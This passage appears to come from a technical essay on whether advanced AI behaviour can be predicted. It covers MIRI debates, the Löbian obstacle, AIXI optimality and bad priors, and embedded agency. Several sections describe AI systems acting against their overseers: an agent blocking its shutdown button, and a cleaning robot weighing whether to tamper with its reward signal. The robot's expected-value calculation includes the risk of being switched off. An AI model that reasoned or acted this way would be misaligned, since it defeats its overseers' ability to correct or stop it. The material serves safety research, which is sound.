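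Small risks to the goals also add up. If each rewrite has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of changing a system's goals, the chance that they are still intact after a thousand rewrites is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%. In MIRI's transcript, Yudkowsky therefore wants proofs at the core of self-modification. He concedes that full Bayesian updating takes too much computation, and suggests proving that the program approximates it without losing accuracy at each rewrite, but says even this is probably impossible. His fallback is a proof that the system can expect its reasoning to improve, without each rewrite adding an independent chance of error.

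The fixed part can be a rule for setting goals instead of a finished list of them. Yudkowsky has in mind a "meta-utility function", which determines the system's utilities from what it learns about the world, for instance about what people want. The designers would then know how the goals depend on the facts without knowing what the goals will turn out to be. He expects this rule to be a tenth of the work, and the rest to be building the AI so that the rule keeps working as the system improves itself.

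### Vinge's principle

Someone can know a program's rules without knowing what it will do. Soares and Fallenstein describe a box containing a complicated contraption that drops a ball into one of two chutes. A reasoner may know exactly how the contraption works and still not know where the ball will come out, because working that out takes too long. They use the example to explain a gap in probability theory, which assumes that a reasoner already knows everything that follows from its beliefs. But the designers of an AI are in the same position as this reasoner when they try to predict what their own program will do.

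Predicting a smarter system is difficult even in principle. The writer Vernor Vinge stressed in 1993 how hard it is for people to predict agents more intelligent than themselves. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff later named a principle after him, which Soares and Fallenstein apply to an agent that builds a smarter successor. The agent cannot check in advance what its successor would do in every situation, because if it could, the successor would not be smarter. Like the proof that superintelligence is unpredictable, this argument applies only to an agent with limited time. Such an agent must therefore reason about its successor abstractly and trust it without knowing its actions.

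Formal logic makes this kind of trust surprisingly hard to justify. Suppose an agent and its successor both use a formal system $T$, strong enough for arithmetic, and each takes an action only after proving in $T$ that the action is safe. The agent would like to reason as follows:

1. The successor will act only if $T$ proves that the action is safe.
2. Whatever $T$ proves is true.
3. So whatever the successor does will be safe.

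The trouble is the second step. Write $\Box\varphi$ for the claim that $T$ proves the statement $\varphi$. By Löb's theorem,

$$\text{if } T\vdash \Box\varphi\rightarrow\varphi,\ \text{ then } T\vdash\varphi.$$

If $T$ could prove, for every statement, that the statement is true if $T$ proves it, $T$ would therefore prove every statement, including the statement that a disastrous action is safe. A consistent agent therefore can't prove in general that whatever it proves is true, and it can't prove this about a successor that reasons in the same way. Soares and Fallenstein call this the Löbian obstacle and report partial solutions in simple models.

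The obstacle blocks one natural way of justifying trust in a successor, but it doesn't rule out others. Yudkowsky says in MIRI's transcript that he never considered it a big obstacle to AI. He valued it because it was precise enough for other people to work on.

### Whether the goals stay where the designer put them

In *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue* (2012), Muehlhauser and Pei Wang argue about the second and third premises. Muehlhauser had earlier agreed with the AGI designer Ben Goertzel that AGI is likely this century and that good results will take careful effort. Wang, an AGI researcher at Temple University, accepted both claims, but only "depending on what is meant by AGI". He defines intelligence as the ability to adapt with insufficient knowledge and resources, an assumption he abbreviates as AIKR. By this definition AIXI is not intelligent at all, and Wang's own system does not approximate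 AIXI.

He argues that a system of this kind uses its beliefs to derive new goals from its initial ones. Since it can't work out everything its beliefs imply, the derived goals need not follow logically from the initial ones. They can conflict with each other, and they may come to dominate its decisions. For example, a warehouse robot whose initial goal is to deliver parcels on time might notice that it is late whenever its battery runs low, and adopt the goal of keeping the battery full. If it has no time to reconsider why it has this goal, it may stay at the charger and leave a parcel undelivered, even though the delivery needed only one short trip. Another robot with the same design but a different history might never develop this habit.

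Wang concludes that designers cannot control the system's goals without controlling all its experience, which is practically impossible. Safety would depend mainly on educating the system well, and designers could not guarantee it, just as parents cannot guarantee that a baby will never become a criminal. Fixing the system's goals, knowledge and resources would guarantee safety, but he thinks the result would be an ordinary, unintelligent computer.

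Muehlhauser replies that experience changes only instrumental goals, which a system pursues as a means to something else. Following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, he argues that an advanced system would have a reason to protect its final goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if it still has them later. But the warehouse robot has the same reason to keep putting parcels first and lacks the time to act on it. Muehlhauser's reply works for a system that can regularly check its instrumental goals against its final ones, but Wang doubts that any real system could always do so.

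Wang's next objection is that even a system with entirely good goals can cause harm through ignorance when it meets something new. Muehlhauser grants that nobody can predict a system's behaviour exactly, because it depends on the system's knowledge and resources. But he thinks that if a system has plenty of both and we know its final goals, we can be fairly confident that it will achieve them. For example, he would expect a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to finish *Super Mario Bros.* in under half an hour to succeed.

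This is only a prediction that the machine will finish the game in time. It doesn't cover what else the machine might do along the way, and Muehlhauser himself expects unintended consequences because nobody knows how to tell such a machine what people want. As with Deep Blue, the prediction also needs separate evidence that the machine is competent. So even if the third premise holds and the prediction comes true, we still don't know whether the machine is safe.

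Wang also denies that building logic or probability theory into the design would guarantee safety. He says that the questions people want answered about an AI are empirical, and that only theorems can be proved. Yudkowsky replies, in MIRI's transcript, that the theorems would be about the AI's reasoning and not its environment, much as engineers prove things about the transistors on a chip. Such a proof could establish a property of the program, such as that it updates its beliefs in an approximately Bayesian way, but whether the program's actions turn out well would still depend on the world, as Wang argued.

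Cox's theorem, a well-known mathematical justification for using probability, requires that a reasoner who can reach a conclusion by two routes arrive at the same degree of belief by both. A limited machine cannot guarantee this, because it may have to stop after following only one route when the other would have given a different degree of belief. To predict its belief, an observer would have to know which route it took as well as the theory it was built on.

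A reader commenting on the dialogue raised a problem with Wang's position too. People are often bad at bringing up children, and an AI child might become far more powerful than its parents. If designers can't guarantee safety, that seems a reason to hold back from building such systems, but Wang argues that researchers have to build them first to learn how to educate them.

### What testing can establish

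The sceptics in MIRI's transcript mostly accept that a powerful AI could be dangerous, but they doubt that proofs about an ideal are the way to make it predictable. Steinhardt suspects that Yudkowsky does not trust statistical guarantees, and Yudkowsky answers that he trusts them for exactly what they cover. After a thousand draws from a barrel without a failure, he accepts that the next draw from the same barrel has less than a one in a thousand chance of failing. (Laplace's rule, a standard Bayesian estimate for such cases, gives 1 in 1,002.) But once a system becomes superintelligent, the draws no longer come from the same barrel, because the system has options that it never had during the tests.

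His example is an AI whose only goal is to produce smiles. It makes people happy 10,000 times without fail while that is the only way to get smiles, but once it can produce smiling faces directly, it fills the world with those instead. Steinhardt and Amodei object that such a brittle system would have failed long before it became dangerous, since the world changes all the time and a capable system has to cope with that. Yudkowsky replies that the AI coped perfectly well, since it achieved its goal before and after the change, and that the programmers had misunderstood it.

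The designers could not have learned the system's goal from tests alone, because 10,000 good results fit a goal of happiness and a goal of smiles equally well. A designer who had written the goal down could have read that it was about smiles. Explicit goals have this advantage only if the system acts on the goal that its designers can read.

Yudkowsky and Steinhardt also discuss whether a guaranteed property can replace knowledge of an agent's goals. Yudkowsky asks for an agent that lets people switch it off. Steinhardt proposes a general method: run any algorithm, but read an extra bit every thousand steps or so, and stop if the bit is a one. The method needs no theory of rationality, and anyone can verify it, like Shannon's routine for legal moves. Yudkowsky objects that an agent trying to build the highest possible stack of red blocks will build a lower one if it stops, so it has a reason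 to put a hand in front of the button or to construct a new machine without the extra bit. The guarantee would still be true, but nobody could use it. The prediction that the agent would block the button follows from the ideal of expected utility together with the agent's goal. Steinhardt considers classical decision theory a bad framework for AI, partly because real systems cannot maximise.

Karnofsky would rather postpone such problems until researchers have more advanced AI to experiment on. Amodei thinks the disagreement depends on transparency, meaning how easily people can read a system's internal workings. He points out that people can inspect a chess program's search tree and summarise which replies it predicts. If this also worked for powerful systems, people could predict their behaviour without building them to any ideal. Yudkowsky agrees that if his problem proves easier than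 he expects, transparency will be the reason.

### Top-level and subsystem reasoning

Top-level reasoning is the part of a system's reasoning that works by algorithms its designers understand. Subsystem reasoning happens inside the components that those algorithms produce, and by default the designers do not understand it.

Google DeepMind chose the tree search, the self-play and the network-training procedure for AlphaGo, its program that beat the world's best Go players. It did not write the reasoning by which a trained network favours one move over another, and that reasoning may include some kind of forecast of where the moves lead. The first premise therefore holds for AlphaGo's search but not for its networks. This does little to weaken the prediction that AlphaGo will win, because the search and the training account for most of its strength.

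The gap would matter more in a system whose best planning took place inside a subsystem. The designers would have stated a goal at the top level, but the actions would come from a planner that training had produced, with whatever goal it happened to acquire. MIRI's researchers feared that ordinary AI development would lead to this, and hoped that a theory of good reasoning would let designers keep the planning where they could see it. The danger would be smaller if the first powerful systems planned only within limited domains, as AlphaGo plans only moves on a Go board, but a bad plan in a domain as wide as business or politics could still do great damage.

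In Yudkowsky's view, designers don't have to understand every component, and the predictability of the whole system depends on what they use the opaque ones for. In MIRI's transcript he is content with an opaque subsystem that searches for proofs, since a separate check can confirm each proof, so long as the subsystem is not a hostile superintelligence. He would also accept a statistical vision module that only forms beliefs, using a well-understood learning algorithm. He becomes nervous when an opaque component chooses policies, and most of all when it controls how the system modifies itself.

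### The dispute over highly reliable agent design

Daniel Dewey led work on technical AI safety at the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder that had given MIRI a grant. His *My current thoughts on MIRI’s “highly reliable agent design” work* (2017) describes the programme as an attempt to give a complete and principled account of reasoning and decision-making, perhaps as an improved version of AIXI. Dewey accepts much of the case for it. He agrees that designers who don't know how an AI should reason will probably make mistakes, that some mistakes would be catastrophic, and that people may be unable to intervene once the system is capable enough.

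His main doubt is whether the account would apply to the systems people build. He had found no case in which anyone used a complete axiomatic description of an AI system to predict, explain or fix a problem in it, and he considers AIXI and Solomonoff induction good examples of this. Perhaps a neural network that predicts its inputs can be described as an approximation of Solomonoff induction, but he doubts that the description would help anyone understand how the network works or how it might fail.

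Dewey put the chance that a mature version of the research would significantly help to build aligned AI at about 20% if researchers did little other work on alignment, and at about 10% given the other work he expected. He based the lower figure largely on a proposal by Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, to train systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve. A very harmful decision would then have to result from a series of steps that people endorse. This argument also predicts a property of a system from its design, and it depends on knowing that the trained system really reasons in the approved way. Dewey admitted that little work had been done on this.

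Nate Soares replied in a comment on Dewey's post that he does not expect AGI code to be free of bugs, and that he thinks a serious flaw would most likely produce a system that doesn't work. He worries instead about early decisions that look small and are hard to undo. For example, the designers of the programming language C chose in the early 1970s to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length at the start, and the choice was still causing security holes decades later. He says AIXI has had limited influence partly because it combines ideas the field already had, such as tree search and penalties for complexity. He points to Bayesian justifications in machine learning as a better example of useful theory.

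Soares and Dewey are partly talking about different kinds of help from theory. An engineer can use Bayesian theory to understand why a learning method makes sense without being able to predict what a network trained by that method will do. A theory might also be exact enough to build an agent from the ground up, which is what the argument from premises needs. A still more ambitious theory would predict the behaviour of any agent, including one trained by someone else. Rice's theorem limits this last kind of theory, because it shows that no procedure can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. A designer can avoid the limit by choosing a program for which she has a proof, but someone who receives a trained network doesn't get to choose the program.

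One commenter on Dewey's post suspected that Christiano's approach looked more promising than MIRI's because it had received less criticism. Christiano answered that his proposals were more concrete and so easier to criticise, and that many of their problems would also arise for MIRI. He noted that Solomonoff induction has reliability problems analogous to those of machine learning, so a designer who used it in place of a neural network would still have to solve them. Dewey said that the evidence most likely to change his mind would be a serious attempt to apply a complete axiomatic description to an existing AI system.

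## What has been proved about the exact ideal

Dewey doubted that a complete description of ideal reasoning would apply to the systems people build. No real computer could run Solomonoff induction or AIXI exactly, but mathematicians have proved a good deal about a hypothetical machine that does. Their results about how well it would predict are much stronger than their results about what it would do.

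### Solomonoff's bound

Let $\mu$ be the process that really produces a sequence, with $K(\mu)$ again the length of its shortest program, in bits. At each step Solomonoff's prior gives every possible next symbol a probability $M_t$, while someone who knew the process would give it $\mu_t$. Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2007), in *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors*, state Solomonoff's result as

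$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\mathbf{E}\sum_{x_t}(M_t-\mu_t)^2\;\le\;K(\mu)\ln 2.$$

The left-hand side takes the squared gap between the two forecasts, adds it up over all symbols and all steps, and averages over the sequences that $\mu$ might produce. If $\mu$ has a 100-bit program, the right-hand side is 69.3. A forecast of a binary sequence that is off by ten percentage points adds $0.1^2+0.1^2=0.02$ to the sum, so the predictor can expect to be that far off at no more than about 3,465 steps, however long it runs. (*Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* gives a bound half as large because it counts the gap for only one of the two symbols.)

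The proof uses the fact that Solomonoff's prior is a weighted sum in which $\mu$ has the weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$. The prior therefore gives any string at least $2^{-K(\mu)}$ times the probability that $\mu$ gives it. Suppose $\mu$ produces one fixed binary sequence and has a 100-bit program. The prior then gives the whole sequence a probability of at least $2^{-100}$. Whenever the predictor predicts the wrong bit, it gave the right one a probability of at most one half, so the probability of the sequence so far at least halves. Since that probability never falls below $2^{-100}$, the predictor makes at most 100 wrong predictions.

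*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives a similar bound for decisions. Suppose each prediction leads to a loss between 0 and 1, depending on how bad the mistake is. Let $L_\xi$ be the total expected loss of a Bayesian who mixes many hypotheses, and $L_\mu$ the total for someone who knows the true process. If the Bayesian's prior gives the true process a weight of $w_\mu$, then

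$$\left(\sqrt{L_\xi}-\sqrt{L_\mu}\right)^2\le 2\ln\frac{1}{w_\mu}.$$

For a 100-bit process, the square roots of the two forecasters' total losses differ by at most 11.8. If the informed forecaster loses 10,000 in total, the Bayesian loses at most about 12,500, or 25% more. If the informed forecaster loses a million, the Bayesian loses at most 2.4% more. This is a prediction about an outcome, like the prediction that Deep Blue would win, but here the system's competence follows from its definition.

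Both bounds require the true process to be among the predictor's hypotheses, so for Solomonoff induction the process must be computable. They also assume that the predictions don't affect what happens next, which holds for a weather forecaster but not for an agent that acts on the world.

Even where the bound holds, it doesn't determine when the errors will occur. Chernov and colleagues discuss a sequence of $l$ zeros followed by ones for ever. If $l$ is a trillion, a short program can still generate the sequence, because $10^{12}$ takes few symbols to write. After a trillion zeros, the predictor assigns a probability close to 1 to another zero, but the next bit is a one. Someone who knows that the process has a short program can be sure that such large errors will be few, but not that the next prediction will be accurate. Chernov and colleagues explain that the prior covers too many processes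 for anyone to say much about its accuracy at a particular step. For simpler classes, such as repeated independent draws, the typical error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so after 10,000 draws it is around 0.01.

The bound can also be far too loose. Suppose the sequence repeats one random colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels, and each whole picture counts as one symbol. The picture contains about 6.3 million bits, so Solomonoff's bound allows millions of errors, though anyone who has seen the picture a few times would expect to see it again. Chernov and colleagues prove a bound on future errors that depends on how much information about the process is still missing. For the repeated picture, it allows only a small, fixed number of errors.

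The predictor learns the picture so fast because it is shown the picture. If it only received a reward for a correct guess, it would have to try one picture after another. Chernov and colleagues note that in such problems the bound can grow to about $2^{K(\mu)}$. A hidden pattern of 10 bits can take up to 1,023 wrong guesses, and one of 100 bits about $10^{30}$. AIXI learns from rewards, so it can face problems like this.

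### What AIXI achieves, and in which environments

Hutter's *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* proves three results about an agent that maximises expected reward over a weighted mixture of environments. AIXI is the case in which the mixture contains all computable environments.

The agent is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy earns at least as much in every environment and more in at least one. This is because the agent maximises a weighted average of its rewards across environments, with every weight positive. A policy that matched it everywhere and beat it somewhere would have a higher average, but the agent's average is already the highest possible.

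Even if an agent is Pareto optimal, another policy could do much better in many environments while doing only slightly worse in one. Hutter therefore proves a stronger property, balanced Pareto optimality, which means that another policy's weighted gains over the agent can't exceed its weighted losses. Suppose a simple environment has a weight of 1/8 and a more complex one has a weight of 1/32. If a policy earns 0.1 less than the agent in the simple environment and the same in all others except the complex one, it can earn at most 0.4 more in the complex one.

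The third result is more relevant to an observer. A policy is self-optimising if, as its lifetime grows, its average reward approaches that of an agent that knew the true environment from the start. Hutter proves that if some policy is self-optimising throughout a class of environments, the Bayesian agent is too.

The class of all computable environments does not meet this condition. Suppose an environment has two buttons, and an agent that presses the left one first gets a reward of 1 for ever, while an agent that presses the right one first gets 0 for ever. In a second environment the buttons are swapped. An agent that has to press a button before it knows which environment it is in cannot be sure of doing well, and it cannot undo a wrong choice. Both environments have short programs, so AIXI has to allow for both, and no policy is self-optimising across the whole class.

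The theorem applies to ergodic Markov decision processes, provided the agent looks further and further ahead over time. In a Markov decision process, the next percept depends only on the current state and the action. The process is ergodic if, roughly speaking, the agent can always get back to any state, as in a maze with no trapdoors. If an observer knows that a Bayesian agent is in such a maze, and that all the agent's hypotheses are such mazes, she can predict that it will eventually do almost as well as an agent with a map. She doesn't need to know the agent's prior or the maze's layout.

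AIXI also learns to forecast its own future rewards correctly in any computable environment, as long as it keeps following its policy. This doesn't extend to actions it never takes, just as someone who has lunch at the same café every day doesn't learn how good the one across the street is.

### Priors that fix the agent's behaviour

Whether AIXI ever tries an unfamiliar option depends on its prior. Leike and Hutter (2015) show in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that a suitable choice of the universal Turing machine that defines this prior can make AIXI follow almost any policy.

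Leike and Hutter start with an ordinary universal prior and any computable policy, which they call a dogma. They add an environment that produces the percepts the ordinary prior predicts for as long as the agent obeys the dogma. After the first disobedient action, the environment gives a reward of 0 forever. The combination, which they call a dogmatic prior, is still universal because it gives every computable environment some positive weight.

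For example, an agent might earn 1 for each bit it predicts correctly and 0 otherwise. The dogma is a rule that gets only every third bit right, so it earns 1/3 on average. If we set the threshold $\varepsilon$ in Leike and Hutter's construction to 0.1, the punishing environment has a weight of $1/(1+\varepsilon)=10/11$ while the agent obeys the dogma, and the ordinary prior has the remaining $1/11$.

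| | Value under the ordinary prior (weight 1/11) | Value in the punishing environment (weight 10/11) | Expected value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Obey the dogma | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Disobey, in the best possible case | 1 | 0 | 0.09 |

AIXI obeys and earns 1/3, although it would earn 1/2 by tossing a coin. It may even know the next bit and still not announce it. More data doesn't help, because the punishing environment and the ordinary prior make the same predictions for an agent that obeys, so the weights stay at 10/11 and 1/11. AIXI might risk disobeying only if it came to expect less than about 0.1 from following the dogma. It still has all its hypotheses, unlike the shortened program in the earlier toy case. It updates its beliefs perfectly, maximises expected reward and correctly forecasts what it will earn.

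This makes the choice of programming language far more important for action than for prediction. Leike and Hutter calculate that the machine behind this dogmatic prior needs at most 4 extra bits to run programs written for the ordinary machine. Those 4 bits raise the limit on a Solomonoff predictor's errors from 100 to about 104, but the same change of machine can determine everything AIXI does.

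An observer who knows that AIXI has a dogmatic prior can predict its exact actions for as long as following the dogma has a high enough expected reward. But she could make the same predictions about a simple program that follows the dogma and has no theory of rationality. If she knows only that the system is an AIXI, she can rule out very little about its behaviour.

Leike and Hutter also construct an indifference prior for an agent with a fixed lifetime. In the two-action case, every program for their machine starts with a string of random bits, one for each cycle, and the machine uses these bits to decide whether to reverse each of the agent's actions before the environment receives it. Since each action is equally likely to be reversed or not, the agent expects the same rewards whatever it does. Every policy is then optimal, and the rule for breaking ties determines the agent's whole life.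 If it follows Hutter's suggestion and takes the alphabetically first option, it will do the same thing in every cycle. (Leike and Hutter consider this machine unnatural, since it has no programs as short as the agent's lifetime.)

These results undermine the optimality theorems too. Every policy is Pareto optimal when the class contains all computable environments. Suppose one policy turns left at some point where another turns right. Some computable environment leads up to this point and then rewards the left turn for ever and punishes the right turn for ever, so the policy that turns right cannot be at least as good in every environment. The same argument applies to any two policies that behave differently, so even a policy of always doing nothing is Pareto optimal.

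A policy is balanced Pareto optimal exactly when it has the highest Legg-Hutter score, which depends on the universal Turing machine used to weight the environments. An AIXI built on one machine can score close to the minimum on another. For some machines, doing nothing scores almost as high as any policy can. The upper bound that Genewein and colleagues use exists for every machine, but which agents come close to it depends on the machine.

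Even on a fixed machine, knowing that an agent scores close to the maximum is little help in predicting its later behaviour. Leike and Hutter point out that a program could take AIXI's first $k$ actions from a stored table and then repeat one arbitrary action for ever. If each reward counts for 1% less than the one before, everything after step 459 makes up less than 1% of the total. With $k = 459$, the program would score within 0.01 of AIXI but could behave completely differently after that step.

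Hutter described AIXI as "completely defined" and "essentially unique". In a later paper, he and Leike concluded that the theory is relative to the choice of universal Turing machine, though it may still serve as a gold standard.

Nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural machine that could be used to exclude bad priors. Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, show how hard it is to be neutral even about a box that contains an apple, an orange or a carrot. The carrot has a probability of 1/2 if a code first separates fruit from vegetables and then apples from oranges, with equal odds at each stage, but 1/3 if each object has its own letter. Requiring a machine to have a short translation to and from some reference machine limits how strange it can be, but someone still has to choose the reference machine. Markus Müller proposed weighting universal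 machines by how easily they simulate one another and looking for a stable distribution, but no such distribution exists.

The dogmatic agent stays wrong because it never tests its belief about disobedience, so another remedy is to change the agent so that it explores more. Leike and Hutter describe BayesExp, an agent designed by Tor Lattimore that adds phases of exploration. In any computable environment, the gap between its value and the best value still available shrinks to zero on average over time, whatever its prior. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, proves a related result for Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs and acts for a while as if that environment were real. The random draw makes this agent's individual choices harder to predict, but its long-run performance is easier to predict.

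These guarantees compare the agent with the best policy from its current position, not from the start. An agent that has pressed the wrong button and will never receive any more reward still fully meets the standard, since no policy could now do better. BayesExp may also have to explore when its own beliefs imply that doing so is extremely harmful or dangerous. Leike proves a stronger guarantee for Thompson sampling. If the agent can recover from its mistakes, its total shortfall in reward compared with the best policy from the start grows more slowly than time. That assumption is in doubt for the machines that worry Yudkowsky.

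### Seizing the reward signal

Some predictions about AIXI may be correct and still describe behaviour its designers don't want. The AIXI formula adds up the reward numbers in the percepts and contains nothing about why the designers send them. If AIXI finds a way to set the numbers itself, and expects more total reward from this than from doing what the designers want, it will do so.

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau imagined agents modelled on AIXI with access to a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent change its own inputs however it likes. They argued that a reward maximiser would use the box to give itself the highest reward. It could then lose reward only by losing the box or its own code, so under reasonable conditions it would behave like an agent whose sole task was to survive. An agent that sought knowledge would have no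 use for the box, because it would learn nothing new from inputs it had chosen itself.

In 2022, Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne extended the argument in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*. They argued that the agent's data would leave it unsure what its reward depends on, without assuming that it starts out knowing about any such device. Suppose people send a cleaning robot a high number when the rooms are clean. The robot can suppose that its reward depends on the rooms being clean, or only on the number that reaches its memory. Both hypotheses fit everything it has seen, so it will never learn which is right by doing honest work.

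A simple calculation shows why it might want to find out. Suppose the robot earns 0.6 a day by cleaning and has 100 days left, so cleaning will earn it 60. It could spend the first day tampering with the number instead. If only the number counts, it will earn 1 a day from then on, or 100 in total. If clean rooms count, it will lose the first day's reward and go back to cleaning, which leaves it with 59.4. If $w$ is the probability it gives to the hypothesis that only the number counts, tampering is worthwhile when

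$$100w+59.4(1-w)>60,$$

which is true whenever $w$ is above about 1.5%.

The result depends on the robot losing little by experimenting. Suppose it believes that people who value clean rooms would switch it off for good as soon as they caught it tampering. A failed experiment would then lose it all 60, so it should tamper only if $w$ is above 60%. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne likewise assume that the agent doesn't lose too much by experimenting. They also assume that it can think of the relevant hypotheses, that it has no strong built-in bias towards the one its designers intended, and that its actions are varied enough for tampering to be possible.

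Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior shows that the assumption about bias matters. If the dogma is to leave the reward channel alone, AIXI will leave it alone as long as it expects enough reward from doing so. So not every AIXI would seize the reward. But a designer relying on such a prior would have to write down a policy that does the job well and never tampers with the channel in any situation, and writing that policy is most of the original problem.

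Another objection is that the argument is about agents that plan to maximise reward. A system trained with rewards may instead pursue something else that happened to bring rewards during training. Whether the prediction applies to such a system depends on what it has learned, which nobody can derive from the AIXI formula.

### An agent missing from its own hypotheses

AIXI can consider changing its reward channel, because doing so would change its later percepts, but it cannot consider a change to its own program. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call AIXI a Cartesian dualist, after Descartes's view that mind and body are separate. They compare it to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't believe that the game is simulating him.

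AIXI's hypotheses are all computable environments, but AIXI itself is not computable. If its world contains another AIXI, or a system that predicts it by simulating it exactly, then the true environment is not among the first AIXI's hypotheses. Solomonoff's and Hutter's theorems assume that it is, so their guarantees no longer apply. In these cases AIXI's prior lacks what game theorists call a grain of truth, which means that it doesn't give positive probability to the true environment, including how the other agents behave.

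One obvious repair is to use a single universal prior to predict the whole history, treating the agent's actions the same way as its percepts. Wyeth and Hutter call the resulting agent Joint AIXI. They say people had usually assumed, without proof, that it would fail.

One test of Joint AIXI uses an environment that copies the agent's last action, so the agent sees a 1 after a 1 and a 0 after a 0. Ordinary AIXI learns this easily. But for at least one sequence of actions, Joint AIXI's prior never settles on a high probability that the next percept will be a copy. Over time, the probability it gives to the percepts that occur falls to zero.

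The failure occurs because Solomonoff's prior can leave some probability unassigned, to allow for sequences that stop. For example, it might assign a probability of 0.6 to a 1 and 0.1 to a 0, leaving 0.3 for the chance that nothing comes next. Normalising rescales the first two to 0.86 and 0.14. Wyeth and Hutter show that after normalisation the prior does learn the copying environment, and any other deterministic environment with a computable rule, whatever the actions. The original prior therefore failed because it kept giving probability to the sequence ending, not because it favoured the wrong bit.

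Neither result settles how Joint AIXI would behave. The failure requires a sequence of actions that is chosen to cause it and that no program can generate. Nobody knows whether Joint AIXI would ever choose such actions. The repair covers deterministic environments, and Wyeth and Hutter doubt that it extends to environments that involve chance.

Researchers at MIRI took another approach, using a device called a reflective oracle. Like the halting oracle that AIXI would need, it is imaginary, but it answers questions about programs that can consult the oracle themselves. This sounds paradoxical, because a program could ask what it is about to do and then do the opposite. Suppose a program asks whether the chance that it will output a 1 is greater than one half, and outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no:

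1. If the oracle always answers yes, the program never outputs a 1, so the answer is wrong.
2. If the oracle always answers no, the program always outputs a 1, so the answer is wrong again.
3. If the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs a 1 exactly half the time.

In the last case the true chance is exactly one half, and the rules for a reflective oracle allow it to answer at random then, so there is no contradiction.

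If AIXI and its hypotheses can both use a reflective oracle, one of those hypotheses can be a world that contains AIXI. The agent then has a grain of truth, and no longer has a reason to treat its own actions as if an adversary had chosen them. Wyeth and Hutter think this neatly resolves the problems they found in Joint AIXI. A program can approach the answers of at least one reflective oracle in the limit, so the agent is closer to being computable than one might expect.

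Leike uses a class of policies built on this oracle to prove that if several agents share any computable environment and each uses Thompson sampling over the class, they eventually come close to a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent could gain much by changing its policy alone. We can therefore predict this property of their joint behaviour, but not which equilibrium they reach. For example, two drivers who meet on a narrow road are in equilibrium whether both keep left or both keep right.

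*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* combines reflective oracles with an agent that predicts its own actions. The agent's hypotheses are whole universes that include the agent, and simpler universes have more weight. The agent therefore starts out inclined to believe that other agents resemble it, and treats its own choices as evidence about theirs. Suppose a universe contains two agents with 50-bit programs. If the programs are unrelated, describing both takes 100 bits. If they are the same, it takes 50 bits for the program and perhaps 10 more to say that it occurs twice. The second description is 40 bits shorter, so that universe's prior weight is about a trillion times greater.

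In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, this removes the ambiguity in the definition of expected utility. Let $p$ be the probability the agent assigns to the other player making the same choice. Cooperating is worth $3p$, and defecting is worth $p+5(1-p)$. The agent cooperates if $p$ is above 5/7, or about 71%. With an exact copy, $p$ is 1, so it cooperates. To predict the agent's choice, an observer who knows that it reasons this way must also know how similar it believes the other player to be.

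The paper proves that its agents have the grain of truth they need to predict one another without an endless regress. It also proves that they come close to what it calls a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent does the best it can according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how similar the others are. This guarantee is limited because those beliefs can be wrong about actions that nobody takes. The paper also defines an embedded equilibrium, in which the agents take their true similarities into account, but its convergence theorem is for the subjective kind.

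An agent can predict its own actions without knowing what would happen if something damaged the hardware that chooses them. Orseau and Ring proposed a more radical model in 2012, in which the agent is only some of the bits on the tape of the machine that computes the universe. Anything that can happen to the rest of the tape can also happen to the agent. Wyeth and Hutter agree that this model seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is useful.

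They consider AIXI with a reflective oracle an excellent approach, with one serious limitation. It still has unlimited computing power, so it isn't clear how it would treat the chance to improve itself. It would gain nothing from a faster version of its own program, whereas Omohundro and Yudkowsky saw the main difficulty as predicting a system that rewrites itself because its thinking is limited.

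## What is lost when the ideal is made computable

Running Solomonoff induction or AIXI on a real machine requires replacing it with a program that stops and gives an answer. The proofs about the exact ideal don't automatically apply to that program. Some still hold for a program that may keep revising its answer forever, but the most important ones fail for any program that has to answer by a deadline.

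### Grades of computability

A program can compute π to as many correct digits as anyone wants, with a known limit on the error. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes how to approximate Solomonoff's prior for a string from below. A program runs all other programs in parallel and adds each one's weight to a total as soon as it has printed the string. The total never falls, but, unlike with π, nobody can work out in general how much weight is still missing.

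Predictions are harder to approximate, because each one is a ratio of two such totals and can rise or fall as the search continues. Suppose the search has found programs with a total weight of 0.010 that print the data, and programs with 0.008 of that weight print a 1 next. The predicted probability of a 1 is then 0.8. If the search later finds a program with a weight of 0.010 that prints a 0 next, the probability drops to 0.4. If it then finds one with a weight of 0.030 that prints a 1, the probability rises to 0.76. The estimates eventually converge, so the prediction is limit computable, but a later estimate can be worse than an earlier one.

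| Grade | What a program can provide | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computable | The value to any precision, with a known error | The digits of π |
| Lower semicomputable | Guesses that only rise towards the value | Solomonoff's prior for a string |
| Limit computable | Guesses that settle in the end but may go up and down first | Solomonoff's predictions |
| Beyond limit computable | No program's guesses are sure to settle | AIXI in its original form with an infinite horizon, for some universal Turing machines |

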